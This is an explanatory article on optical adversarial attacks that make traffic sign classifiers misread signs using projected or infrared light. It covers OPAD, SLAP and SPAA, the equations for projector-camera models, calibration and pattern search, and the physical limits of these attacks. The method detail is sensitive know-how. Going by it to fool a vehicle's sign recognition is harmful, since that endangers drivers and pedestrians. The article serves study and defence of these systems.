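# Optical adversarial attacks on traffic signs: how structured light makes a vision model misread a sign

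## What is an optical adversarial attack on a traffic sign?

An optical adversarial attack on a traffic sign is an attempt to make a computer vision system misread the sign by shining light on it, without painting, covering or moving it. In *Optical Adversarial Attack*, Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan (2021) of Purdue University projected a computed pattern of light onto a real metal stop sign outdoors. A neural network trained to recognise road signs labelled the camera's picture of it "speed limit 30", though a person would still see a stop sign with odd lighting. Their method, OPAD (OPtical ADversarial attack), uses structured illumination, which is light whose colour and brightness vary from point to point in a chosen pattern. They report that plain, even light from the same projector leaves most classifiers' answers correct, so extra brightness alone does not account for the error.

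Other groups have caused similar errors with laser beams, lights that flicker too fast for people to notice, and infrared light that people cannot see. It is less clear whether these attacks endanger cars on public roads, because many of the experiments tested one component of a car's vision system on its own.

### How a car reads a sign

Many new cars have a camera behind the windscreen. Traffic sign recognition (TSR) is the part of the driving system that finds road signs in the camera's images and identifies them. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, checked the websites and manuals of the fifteen best-selling car brands in the United States and found TSR in at least thirteen. Some systems only inform the driver, while others pass the result to software that controls the car.

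Reading a traffic sign involves two tasks, detection and classification. A detector searches the whole camera frame and draws a box around anything that looks like a sign. The system then cuts out the box, rescales it to a fixed size and passes it to a classifier, which names the sign. Researchers often study the two tasks separately. *The German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark*, from the Institut für Neuroinformatik, tests only detection, on 900 full images with zero to six signs in each. Popular detectors such as YOLO do both tasks, outputting a box and a label together. The distinction still matters when interpreting experiments, because a pattern that fools a classifier on a cropped picture may not affect a detector.

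One typical classifier for German signs takes in an image of 48 by 48 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, or 6,912 numbers in total. It computes 43 scores, one for each kind of sign. A final step, the softmax function, turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. These are the output probabilities, or confidences, and the label with the largest one is the classifier's answer.

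*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) reports such confidence scores for a stop sign with stickers on it. From five feet away, straight on, the network gave "stop" 0.40 and "speed limit 45" 0.27. From ten feet, with the same sign and stickers, it gave "speed limit 45" 0.48 and "stop" 0.23. A network can also be highly confident and wrong, as the attacks below show.

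### GTSRB and LISA

Much of the published work on attacking signs uses small neural networks trained on two public collections of photographs. The larger is the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, or GTSRB. *Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012) describes its 51,840 images, taken from about ten hours of daytime video of German roads. They show more than 1,700 physical signs of 43 kinds, and the smallest are 15 by 15 pixels. A committee of neural networks labelled 99.46% of the test images correctly, compared with 98.84% for the average human tester and 99.22% for the best one. More than 15% of the committee's errors came from a single diamond-shaped right-of-way sign, in frames where ordinary light had overexposed it and mostly washed out its yellow centre.

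LISA, the American collection, has 47 types of sign and 7,855 labelled examples in 6,610 video frames, some in colour and some in grey. Because several types are rare, Eykholt and colleagues kept only the 17 most common when they trained LISA-CNN, a four-layer network that correctly classified 91% of its test images. Their second network, GTSRB-CNN, reached 95.7%. They had no German stop sign to test, so they replaced the stop signs in the German data with American ones. Gnanasambandam and colleagues followed the same work when they trained their own sign classifier on GTSRB, which would explain why an American stop sign was classified as a speed limit from the German list.

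These networks are tiny by current standards, and GTSRB-CNN is less accurate than the average person in the 2012 test. So an attack that fools them is weaker evidence than one that fools a strong system.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gives a wrong answer, while a person would still read it correctly. Christian Szegedy and colleagues first described the phenomenon in deep networks, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They were puzzled that a network could do well on pictures it had never seen, yet fail on pictures that look identical to ones it gets right. They guessed that these inputs are extremely improbable in natural data but lie close to almost every natural picture. An ordinary photograph would hardly ever be one by accident, but a deliberate search could find one easily.

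A very cheap search followed a year later. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the picture as a list of pixel values, y is its correct label, and θ denotes the network's weights. J is the loss, which grows as the network gives the correct label less probability. The gradient ∇ₓJ has one entry per pixel value, which measures how fast the loss rises as that value increases. FGSM uses only the sign of each entry. It brightens a pixel by ε if that would raise the loss, and darkens it by ε if darkening would. To target a particular wrong label, the attacker replaces y with that label and subtracts the step, which lowers the loss for that label.

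Such a small step can matter because it changes thousands of pixel values, and all the changes shift the classifier's result in the same direction. Take the simplest classifier, which multiplies every pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If each of n values goes up by ε where its weight is positive and down by ε where its weight is negative, the total rises by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight, ignoring sign. This can be a large change even when ε is small, because n is large. Suppose the picture has 6,912 values on a scale from 0 to 1, the weights average 0.1 in size, and each value moves by 0.01, which is too little for a person to notice. The total goes up by about 6.9. In a classifier with two possible answers, that is enough to raise the probability of the wrong one from 5% to 98%. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the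 total by less than 0.1.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a simple linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. They changed each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range, which left the digits readable to people, and the model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. A deeper network that recognised all ten digits got 89.4% of the altered images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers.

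They concluded that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. This explanation has held up less well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks bend significantly along the short line from a normal picture to its FGSM version, and more often than in a random direction. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in their survey *State-of-the-art optical-based physical adversarial attacks*, list rival explanations, such as gaps in the training data, and report no agreement on the cause. The sum above is exact for a linear classifier but only a rough guide for a deep one.

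If the network bends along the way, it makes sense to take shorter steps and look again after each. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π[ xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xᵗ, y)) ]

Each round takes a small FGSM step of size α from the current picture xᵗ. The operation Π then pulls the result back into the set of allowed changes, for instance those that keep every pixel within ε of its original value. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around the same picture and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients will do much better. PGD has since become the standard benchmark attack, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), and the Purdue group used it on the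 stop sign.

In an attack with light, Π is the awkward part of the formula, because a projector can only add light to what is already there, while a program can set a pixel in a file to any value.

### From stickers to light

FGSM and PGD in their original form are digital attacks. They change the image after the camera has taken it, so the attacker needs access to the car's own data. A physical attack instead changes the scene before the camera captures it. Alexey Kurakin and colleagues took the first step in 2016, when they printed altered pictures, viewed them through a phone camera and found that a network still got them wrong. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) recounts that one group reported in 2017 that such attacks were hard to carry out under realistic changes of view, and that others soon built attacks that worked despite those changes.

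The best known of these is the sticker attack by Eykholt and colleagues. They searched for one pattern that worked across many photographs of a stop sign, taken at different distances and angles, with artificial crops and changes of brightness. A mask confined the pattern to a few patches on the sign so that it would pass for graffiti, and a penalty term discouraged colours that a printer cannot reproduce. They counted the attack as successful at a given position if the network read the clean sign correctly and the altered sign as "speed limit 45". One set of black and white stickers succeeded from all fifteen positions they tried, between 5 and 40 feet away. From a car moving at up to 20 miles per hour, it succeeded in 84.8% of the sampled video frames.

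The team got those figures after cropping every image by hand, so the classifier always got a well-centred sign. With partly random crops, the same kind of stickers had an average success rate of 70% on LISA-CNN. The sceptics showed that the stickers did not fool the leading detectors of the day, although Eykholt and colleagues soon reported an improved version that did work on a detector.

A sticker also stays on the sign, where every driver and police officer can see it. *SLAP* (Martinovic, 2020) argues that printed patches are obvious and can't be changed once they are up, and proposes a light projector instead. The attacker can turn the projection on for one car and off for the next, change the pattern, or light the whole object, whereas a patch covers only part of it. The attacker doesn't have to touch the sign, and the projection leaves nothing on it once the light is off.

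Unlike a sticker, a light source needs power for as long as the attack lasts and a clear line of sight to the sign. It must be bright enough relative to the light already falling on the sign, so the same projector is less effective at noon than at dusk. The camera may also fail to capture a faint pattern. Fang and colleagues point out that sensors lose very small changes, which is why most physical attacks are strong enough for people to see.

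One way around that last problem is to use near-infrared light, which is just beyond the red end of human vision but can still be recorded by silicon camera sensors. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues, 2026) presents a rotating infrared display that the researchers built for this purpose and compares it with earlier attacks. In the last column, "transfer" means that a pattern made for one model also works on another.

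| Attack | Pattern can change | On-off control | Hidden from people | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed stickers | no | no | no | no |
| Visible projection | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Visible laser beam | no | yes | no | no |
| Infrared laser | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Fixed infrared light | no | yes | yes | no |
| Rotating infrared display | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The inventors assigned the ratings themselves, and their device scores best in every column. Wang and colleagues list the same sticker attack as one that did transfer between models in the physical world. The table also has no column for contact with the sign, where the rotating display would have scored worse because someone has to mount it on the sign beforehand. With a typical camera, the display works only in low light, around dawn or at night, because the exposure must be long enough to capture a full turn.

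### The attacker's goals and knowledge

A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives one chosen wrong answer, such as "speed limit 30", while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer. This affects the attack success rate, which is the share of frames or trials in which the attack has its intended effect. Eykholt and colleagues tried to make a network read a right-turn warning as a stop sign and succeeded from 11 of 15 positions, a rate of 73%. The network gave other wrong labels from the remaining four positions, so the same photographs would give a rate of 100% for an untargeted attack. Success rates from two studies may therefore not be comparable.

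A hiding attack makes the system miss a real sign, and an appearing attack makes it report a sign that is not there. The OPAD attack on a stop sign is neither, because the network received a picture of a sign and gave it the wrong label. But for a car that relies on the label, reading a stop sign as a speed limit has the same effect as missing the stop sign.

FGSM and PGD are white-box attacks because the attacker needs the model's weights to compute the gradient. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't know the model's internals. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) divides black-box attacks by the information available to the attacker. If the model returns confidences, the attacker can try many inputs and use the changes in confidence to guide the search. If it returns only a label, the attacker can search the same way but with less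 information. Without any such feedback, the attacker can compute a pattern against another model and hope that it also works on the target.

Carmakers do not publish their models, so transfer is the realistic way to attack a commercial car, but it is unreliable. When Wang and colleagues tried to transfer printed attacks to four car models, 28 of 30 combinations had no effect.

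## Why does a pattern computed on a screen change when it is projected onto a sign?

FGSM and PGD produce pixel values that would fool the classifier if the camera recorded them exactly. But light from a projector reflects off a painted metal plate that is also lit by other sources, then passes through a lens to the camera's sensor. Each stage changes the light's colour or brightness. When Gnanasambandam and colleagues projected a digital attack pattern without correcting for these changes, the camera recorded a weakened version and the classifier still gave the right answer.

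An attacker could adjust the pattern by trial and error with a projector and camera, but this would be very slow. Huang and Ling (2020) note in *SPAA*, a study of projector attacks on image classifiers, that measuring the gradient this way takes a separate projection for every colour channel of every pixel. A pattern of 256 by 256 pixels would need 196,608 projections and photographs per step.

The attacker can instead use a projector-camera model, a formula or small network that predicts what the camera will record when the projector shows a given pattern on a given surface. This lets the attacker run the whole search on a computer and project only the finished pattern.

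### The path of the light

Each point on the sign appears at a pixel in the camera's picture. For each point, the computer sends the projector three numbers between 0 and 1, f = (f_R, f_G, f_B), which set the amounts of red, green and blue. Image files usually store these as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so 140 means 140/255, or about 0.55.

A projector's light output follows a curve called the radiometric response, M, which typically rises slowly at first and then steeply, so brightness is not proportional to the input value, f. A common approximation is M(f) = f^2.2, which gives about 22% of full brightness for an input of 0.5. Every projector has its own curve, which stays the same whatever surface the light falls on.

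When the light reaches the sign, the paint reflects some colours more than others. Red paint reflects long wavelengths well and absorbs most of the others, including most of a projector's green light. The camera detects the reflected light with separate red, green and blue sensors, which do not exactly match the projector's three colours. *Methods and systems for compensating an image projected onto a surface*, a patent by Nayar, Grossberg and colleagues (2010), gives the example of turning up the projector's green. This raises the camera's green reading, but it may also raise the red and blue readings, because those sensors respond slightly to green light too.

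Each of the projector's three colours can therefore affect each of the camera's three readings, which makes nine numbers. They form a 3-by-3 colour mixing matrix, V. Nayar, Peri and colleagues, in *A Projection System with Radiometric Compensation for Screen Imperfections*, derived its entries from the physics of the light:

V_LK = ∫ w_K(λ) s(λ) q_L(λ) dλ

Here K is one of the projector's colours and L is one of the camera's, so V_GR is the effect of the projector's red light on the camera's green reading. At each wavelength λ, w_K(λ) is the strength of the projector's light, s(λ) is the share that the surface reflects towards the camera, and q_L(λ) is the camera's sensitivity. The integral multiplies the three at every wavelength and adds up the results.

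V differs between a stop sign's red background and its white letters because s(λ) depends on the paint. It can also vary within one colour of paint, for instance because a projector's light is dimmer towards the edges of its picture. Gnanasambandam and colleagues therefore give every pixel its own V, and their patterns worked more often than ones based on a single colour correction for the whole scene.

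Finally, there is the ambient light, which reflects off the sign whether the projector is on or not. Its contribution to the pixel is b = (b_R, b_G, b_B). Putting the stages in order gives the full model for one pixel, where g is the colour that the camera records:

g = V M(f) + b

For the camera's red reading alone, this is g_R = V_RR M(f_R) + V_RG M(f_G) + V_RB M(f_B) + b_R.

### A worked example on red paint

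Here are some made-up but plausible numbers for a pixel on the red part of a sign. The three middle columns are the matrix V, and the last column is the camera's reading when the projector shows full white, which makes M(f) = (1, 1, 1).

| Camera reading | Ambient light (b) | Projector's red | Projector's green | Projector's blue | Total at full white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
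| Green | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Blue | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

A white pixel would need three high and roughly equal readings. Even at full power, the green reading is only 0.18 and the blue 0.15, so no projection can make this paint look white. Turning the red light off and leaving green and blue at full strength gives (0.24, 0.14, 0.14), a dull, dark red. Martinovic and co-authors found the same limit on a real stop sign when they developed SLAP. The red paint could take on different shades of red, while the white parts could also turn bluish. A printed sticker, by contrast, can be black or white anywhere on the sign.

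Projection also weakens small changes in the pattern. Suppose the projector starts from an even grey of 140/255, the baseline that Gnanasambandam and colleagues used outdoors, and the attack adds a step of 0.05, or about 13/255. With the 2.2 curve, raising f from 0.549 to 0.599 raises the projector's brightness from 0.267 to 0.324. Multiplying the difference by V_RR = 0.50 gives a change of about 7/255 in the camera's red reading. For green, V_GG is 0.08 and the change is about 1/255. Both figures leave out the spill from the other two colours. A pattern with equal steps in all three colours therefore reaches the camera at about half strength in red and almost disappears in green and blue.

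To increase the green reading by the full 13/255, the attacker would have to raise the green input from 140 to about 242. This would also add about 5/255 to both the red and blue readings, so the attacker would have to lower the other two inputs to compensate. Darkening is harder still, because even switching the green light off lowers the green reading by only about 5/255.

A stronger projector would help against ambient light, but it would not correct the colours. As Nayar and colleagues point out, a surface multiplies the light that falls on it, so extra brightness leaves the colour proportions unchanged. To correct them, the attacker has to change the pattern, which requires knowing V, M and b.

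### Six photographs

The method for estimating them comes from work on displays. Nayar and colleagues wanted a projector to work on any wall, without a white screen. They photographed the wall under known patterns and used the photographs to correct each picture before projecting it. On a surface with dark grey squares, the correction reduced the typical error, which had exceeded 60 out of 255 brightness levels in the worst cases, to less than 3.

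In *Making one object look like another* (2004), the same four researchers, Grossberg, Peri and colleagues, then used a projector to give one everyday object the appearance of another. They suggested uses in product design, education and adaptive camouflage. According to *DiffPC* (2026), a paper on projector correction, their main extension to the earlier model was the term for ambient light. They could also estimate the whole model from six photographs, whatever the object.

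OPAD adopts this procedure, which removes the unknowns by subtraction and division. The first two photographs of the sign differ only in the amount of red light from the projector. Subtracting one from the other cancels the ambient light and the contributions of green and blue, which are the same in both, and leaves only the effect of the extra red light. For the pixel in the table, the changes in the three readings would be in the ratio 0.50 : 0.04 : 0.01, whatever the shape of the projector's curve. Two more photographs, one with extra green and one with extra blue, supply the other two columns of V in the same way. All three comparisons share one plain grey photograph, so this part takes four photographs in total.

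With these ratios, a computer can undo the colour mixing, so that each corrected reading depends on only one of the projector's colours. The curve M still has to be measured. Nayar and colleagues had done this by projecting 255 levels of grey one after another and recording the response at each pixel. The shortcut is to project a single picture containing all 256 levels, running from black to white repeatedly across the surface. This relies on the curve having the same shape everywhere, which it should because there is only one projector.

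Different pixels in that picture lie on different paint, so their readings are not directly comparable. The method therefore rescales each one using two photographs under plain grey light, one darker and one brighter:

n = (g̃ − g̃_dark) / (g̃_bright − g̃_dark)

g̃ is a reading after the computer undoes the colour mixing. The subtractions remove the ambient light and the division removes the effect of the paint, leaving a number that depends only on the projector's input. Plotting n against f for many pixels traces the shape of M. The darker grey photograph is already among the first four, so the brighter one and the black-to-white picture bring the total to six. The ambient term doesn't require a separate photograph because it is part of the constant left at each pixel after subtracting the projector's predicted contribution.

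The attacker also has to run the model backwards, calculating the input that would produce a desired reading. This requires a curve that always rises, so that each brightness corresponds to exactly one input. Even then, small errors can become large ones at either end of the curve. With the 2.2 curve, raising the input from 0.90 to 0.95 adds about eleven times as much light as raising it from 0.10 to 0.15. A small error in the input therefore causes a large error in the light near the top of the curve, while near the bottom a small error in the measured light causes a large error in the calculated input. Gnanasambandam and colleagues kept their inputs in the middle of the range.

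### Learning the colours instead

SLAP fits a model to measurements instead of using a formula. Martinovic and co-authors projected 27 plain colours onto the sign one at a time, covering every combination of three levels each of red, green and blue, and filmed the result. For each pair of paint colour and projected colour, they averaged the colour the camera recorded. They then trained a small neural network with two hidden layers to predict the recorded colour from the paint colour and the projected colour.

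The camera complicated this process. In dim light it automatically raised its sensitivity, which made pixel values vary from frame to frame even though nothing moved, so the team took the median of ten frames. It also needed a few frames to adjust after each change of colour, so the team left ten frames without projection between colours.

The trained network matched the recorded colours to within 1% per channel, but Martinovic and co-authors measured this on the colours they had used for training, so it is weaker evidence of accuracy on the colours in between. An accurate model does not guarantee a strong attack. As the room got brighter, the error summed over the three channels fell from 0.020 at 120 lux to 0.011 at 600 lux, probably because a projector changes the sign's appearance less in bright light, so there is less to predict.

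OPAD's formula treats the recorded colour as a weighted sum of the projector's three brightnesses plus a constant, with weights that can differ at every pixel. SLAP's network can learn more complicated relationships between colours, but it applies one rule to the whole sign. If two points look the same without the projector, the network gives the same result for both under any given projected colour. This is reasonable for a flat, evenly lit sign with two colours of paint, but it would fail if the projector lit one side much more strongly than the other.

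A network trained on recorded colours can learn two effects of the camera and projector without anyone having to describe them. First, many cameras apply a brightness curve before they save a picture. Nayar and colleagues measured that curve separately and removed its effect, whereas OPAD's formula has no term for it. Second, some projectors mix in extra white light by an amount that depends on all three colour inputs together, so a separate curve for each colour is only approximately right.

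Huang and Ling trained a larger network on whole pictures. One part learns how the projected picture bends and stretches as it lands on the scene, and the other learns how the colours change. The network also receives a map of where the projector's light can reach. They had criticized a simpler method that first computes an altered photograph and then works out what to project to obtain it. The altered photograph may require changes in a shadow that the beam cannot reach, or more brightness than the projector can produce. Including these physical limits in the search avoids such changes.

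### Where the predictions fail

Glare is a problem for any of these models. A glossy surface reflects part of the light like a mirror, and where that reflection enters the camera, it hides the colour of the paint. Gnanasambandam and colleagues give an apple as an example. Their matrix V becomes nearly singular in this case, so very different projected colours produce almost the same reading.

Martinovic and co-authors, however, found traffic signs easier to attack than other objects because the material is so reflective. The two findings are compatible. A surface that sends a lot of the projector's light to the camera makes the entries of V large, which helps the attacker as long as there is no mirror-like highlight. But road signs usually have a coating that returns light towards its source, so that drivers can see them in their headlights. The amount of light that reaches a camera therefore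 depends on the camera's position. Both teams fitted their models from a fixed camera position, and neither model has a term for the viewing angle.

Saturation occurs when a reading reaches its maximum and further light makes no difference. Under the grey baseline, the red reading in the worked example is 0.34. Doubling the camera's sensitivity would raise it to 0.69, which is still below the camera's maximum of 1. Quadrupling the sensitivity would give 1.38, which the camera cannot record, so the pattern would disappear from the red channel. When Gnanasambandam and colleagues tested a real stop sign, their pattern still worked at twice the sensitivity for which they had computed it, but failed at four times, when many pixels were saturated. The projector's power is also limited. Nayar and colleagues could not produce an even light grey on a poster with strong colours because their projector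 was not powerful enough.

A lens that is slightly out of focus blurs the pattern by spreading each pixel's light over its neighbours. OPAD's formula doesn't account for this because it predicts each pixel from its own input alone. A digital attack may brighten one pixel and darken the next, and blur averages away such fine detail. Both teams responded with coarser patterns. OPAD can give a whole block of pixels the same change, and SLAP divides the sign into a grid of 25 by 25 cells with one colour in each.

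Brighter ambient light weakens the projected pattern in the captured image because the camera automatically shortens its exposure. In the formula, b is the same with and without the attack pattern, so a change in ambient light does not by itself alter the difference between the two. But a shorter exposure scales down all the light that the camera collects, including the projector's. In SLAP's indoor measurements, the exposure time dropped from 33 milliseconds at 120 lux to 9 milliseconds at 600 lux. That drop would shrink the change of 7/255 in the worked example to about 2/255.

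More training does not easily solve this. Huang and Ling treat the lighting and the scene as fixed for each set-up, and *DiffPC* reports that most learned models still do poorly when the surroundings change. It proposes an image-generating network that can correct a projected picture in an unfamiliar scene without calibration, provided the scene stays still. The method is meant to improve displays, and the paper includes no attacks.

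The car's camera may also differ from the attacker's. Every entry of V depends on the camera's sensitivity q_L, so a model fitted with the attacker's camera describes only that camera. A small mismatch seems tolerable. Martinovic and co-authors fitted SLAP's model with a webcam and filmed the attacks with a phone, and most of the attacks still worked in dim light.

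## How is the misleading pattern found, and when does none exist?

A projector-camera model predicts the camera's picture for any pattern of light, but the attacker must still choose the pattern. The attacker usually starts from plain grey light and changes its colours step by step, guided by the classifier's gradient. This search can fail because a projector cannot produce every picture that would fool the classifier.

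### OPAD's search

Suppose an even grey input, f₀, gives the clean picture g₀. The attacker adds a change, δ, to the input, and the camera then records g = V M(f₀ + δ) + b. In a targeted attack, the aim is to find the δ that solves this problem:

maximise log P(target | g), subject to ‖g − g₀‖ < α and 0 ≤ f₀ + δ ≤ 1

P(target | g) is the probability that the classifier assigns to the chosen wrong label. The bound α limits how much the recorded picture may change, so that the sign still looks similar. The projector's inputs are also limited to values from 0 to 1.

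Gnanasambandam and colleagues instead write the objective as maximising the loss for the target label. Loss, as usually defined, grows as a label becomes less probable, so this would push the picture away from the target. Their patterns did produce the target labels, so the mistake is probably only in the notation. The version above follows *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, in which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) maximise the log-probability of the target.

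The Purdue group measured the size of the change in two ways. One is the largest change in any single colour value, for which they set α to 0.05. The other is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, for which they usually set α to 0.5. Their supplement lists the same numbers as step sizes, so it is unclear how far a finished pattern could differ from the clean picture.

The problem is easier to solve in terms of the change in the recorded picture, η = g − g₀. The ambient light b cancels out. The attacker then looks for an η that makes the target as probable as possible, is smaller than α and belongs to the feasible set Ω, which contains every change that the projector can produce:

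Ω = { V M(f₀ + δ) − V M(f₀), for all δ with 0 ≤ f₀ + δ ≤ 1 }

Without Ω, this would be an ordinary digital attack, so OPAD can use any existing digital attack as a component. Each round of the search has four steps:

1. An ordinary attack step, for instance from PGD, changes η to make the target more probable.
2. The program runs the projector-camera model backwards to find the projector input that would produce the picture g₀ + η.
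3. It clips that input, replacing values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1.
4. It runs the model forwards to predict what the camera would record, and subtracts g₀ to get the new η.

Suppose the attack step raises the green reading of the red-paint pixel from the worked example by 0.06 and leaves red and blue unchanged. Running the model backwards gives a projector brightness of 113% for green and −10% for blue, neither of which is possible. Clipping them to 100% and 0% and running the model forwards raises green by only 0.051, with errors of 0.003 in red and blue. The next attack step starts from this achievable picture and can make up for the shortfall at other pixels.

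The extra steps add little computing time because V is a small matrix for each pixel and M can be a lookup table. The group ran each PGD attack for 20 rounds and projected only the final pattern. When they left Ω out of an attack on a cardigan, the search produced colours that the projector could not create.

Huang and Ling provide stronger evidence for including the physical limits in the search. They compared SPAA with the two-step method they had criticised, which alters a photograph first and then works out what to project. On 13 indoor scenes and three classifiers, SPAA produced the chosen wrong label in 42% to 73% of attempts and the two-step method in 20% to 41%, with about equally noticeable colour changes. The methods also used different networks to model the projector, which may account for part of the gap.

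### When no pattern exists

To find out when an attack must fail, Gnanasambandam and colleagues analysed a linear classifier with two possible outputs. It computes a weighted sum of the colour values, θᵀg₀, and outputs +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. If the correct output is +1, the attacker needs a change η that lowers the sum by more than θᵀg₀.

Every possible picture can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each colour value. The classifier's decision boundary is a flat surface that cuts this space in two. The clean picture lies on the correct side, and the pictures that differ from it by less than α form a ball of radius α around it. The projector can produce only the pictures that correspond to Ω. An attack exists only if at least one of these pictures lies both inside the ball and across the boundary.

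For a single pixel, the possible projector inputs form a cube, with one axis each for red, green and blue. The projector's response M changes the spacing along each axis, and the colour mixing matrix V then stretches and slants the cube. For the red paint in the example, the cube becomes a slanted box about 0.5 long in the direction of red light and less than 0.1 along its other two edges. Projected light can therefore produce only shades of red on that paint.

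Suppose the classifier changes its answer only if the green reading at this pixel rises by 0.06 while red and blue stay the same. The grey baseline already uses 26.7% of the projector's green light, so turning green up to full power adds only 0.08 × (1 − 0.267), or about 0.0586. Adding red or blue light would raise the green reading further, but it would also raise the red and blue readings, so no pattern meets the requirement, however large α is.

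On a white part of the sign, the green response might be 0.5 instead of 0.08. The projector could then raise the green reading by about 0.37, far more than the attack needs. But if α is 0.05, even a rise of 0.06 is not allowed. The attacker can succeed on the white part by accepting a more visible change. On the red paint, only different equipment or a different baseline would help.

A real classifier rarely depends on one pixel. In the linear case, each colour value can shift the score by its weight times the amount it can change, so many small changes on white paint can make up for the limits on red paint. The attack fails if the largest total shift over the whole picture is still too small to cross the decision boundary.

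Gnanasambandam and colleagues expected rough surfaces and fabrics to be easy to attack because they respond well to changes in each colour of light. A bright red shirt is hard to attack, however, because its red reading is already near the maximum, which leaves very little room for change. The group also kept the inputs in the middle of the range, which reduces Ω further by excluding some changes that the projector could physically make.

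The paper's claim that its theory identifies exactly which objects can be attacked is too strong for the deep networks in its experiments. With a linear classifier, an attacker can calculate the best achievable change and prove when no attack exists. A deep network's boundary is curved and has no simple description, so if PGD fails to find a pattern, one may still exist. The physical part of the analysis still applies, because no search can find a projection outside Ω.

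### Why the light stays visible

In a digital attack, the smallest successful change depends only on how close the picture is to the decision boundary. An optical attack also has to overcome the projector's response, the colour of the surface, and blur. If Ω is narrow in the direction that would fool the classifier most easily, the attacker has to make larger changes in other directions. Gnanasambandam and colleagues therefore conclude that OPAD cannot be made unnoticeable.

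They illustrated this with a real book, trying to make a classifier label it as either a comic book or a pretzel at four values of α from 0.1 to 1.5. The comic book label needed a smaller α than the pretzel label, but the successful patterns were visible in both cases. This supports their conclusion for those attacks, but it does not prove that every optical attack must be visible, because the necessary change depends on the classifier, the target label and the surface.

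Huang and Ling designed SPAA to make the changes as small as possible. The search begins by making the wrong label more probable. Once the predicted probability reaches 0.9 and the change exceeds a minimum size, the search switches to reducing the visible change. It switches back whenever either condition fails. The 0.9 threshold leaves a margin for errors in the projector-camera model. Adding the two goals in one formula worked less well.

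Raising the minimum size from 5 to 11, on SPAA's own scale, increased the success rate of targeted attacks from 42% to 77% on one classifier and from 73% to 98% on another. It also made the changes easier to see, raising the average colour difference from about 2.7 to 4.7 on a scale designed to match human vision, where 1 is roughly the smallest difference people notice.

Both OPAD and SPAA measure the change against a scene that the projector is lighting with plain grey. A small measured change therefore means the pattern looks similar to that grey light. A person who saw the projector switch on would notice a much larger change, especially at dusk.

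### Averaging over many views

OPAD computes its pattern for one camera position. A moving car sees the sign at changing sizes and angles, and a pattern that works in one picture can fail in the next. Athalye and colleagues address this problem with expectation over transformation (EOT), which searches for one change that works on average across many simulated views:

maximise E[ log P(target | t(x′)) ] − λ E[ d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

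Here x is the original, x′ is the altered version, and t is a random transformation such as a rotation or a change of brightness. E is the average over these transformations, d measures the visible difference, and λ sets how heavily the search penalises that difference. At each step, the program draws a new random sample of transformations and follows the average gradient.

In tests on 1,000 photographs with random target labels, each altered photograph received its target label in an average of 96.4% of new random transformations. A classifier also labelled a 3D-printed turtle with an altered surface pattern as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs taken from various viewpoints. It labelled a similarly altered baseball as an espresso, the intended label, in only 59 of 100. Covering a wider range of transformations generally required larger changes to the object. This makes it harder for a projector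 attack to stay within both α and Ω.

Martinovic and co-authors used EOT in SLAP for a hiding attack, so any answer other than "stop sign" would do. Their search solves this problem:

minimise E[ J ] + λ‖S(x, w) − x‖ + TV(w)

The projected picture is w, the sign without projection is x, and S(x, w) is the colour network's prediction of how the sign looks under the projection. J is the probability of "stop sign" for a classifier, or the sum of the stop-sign probabilities over all output boxes for a detector. Detectors often produce several overlapping boxes around one object, and the attack has to suppress all of them to hide the sign.

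The middle term penalises visible changes. Unlike OPAD's α, it sets no fixed limit on them, so the search can accept a more visible pattern if it makes the sign much harder to detect. Since x is the sign without projection, the penalty also covers the overall brightening that OPAD's measure leaves out.

The last term, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring parts of the pattern. It favours smooth patterns, which blur affects less. SLAP's coarse grid also helps at a distance, where a sign may be only 25 pixels wide in the camera's picture and finer details would disappear. To keep the projector's inputs between 0 and 1 without clipping, the team wrote them in terms of the function tanh, whose output is always between −1 and 1.

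To compute the average, the program placed the sign on a post in various road scenes, at sizes between 25 and 90 pixels. It tilted the view by up to 30 degrees, rotated the sign by up to 5 degrees and changed the brightness by up to 13 levels out of 255. It also stretched the sign, because many detectors squeeze a wide camera picture into a square. Every step used newly generated pictures. The search took less than ten minutes for YOLOv3, a fast detector.

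The range of brightness was too small to cover both dim and bright days, so the team measured the sign's colours and computed new patterns for each level of ambient light. The table shows the final value of the whole formula, summed over 20 simulated pictures. Lower values mean a better attack. Mask R-CNN is a slower detector that first proposes regions of the picture and then labels them.

| Ambient light | YOLOv3 | Mask R-CNN | GTSRB-CNN | LISA-CNN |
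|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 lux | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 300 lux | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 1.03 |
| 440 lux | 1.44 | 4.24 | 5.31 | 2.45 |
| 600 lux | 1.80 | 5.92 | 9.12 | 8.16 |

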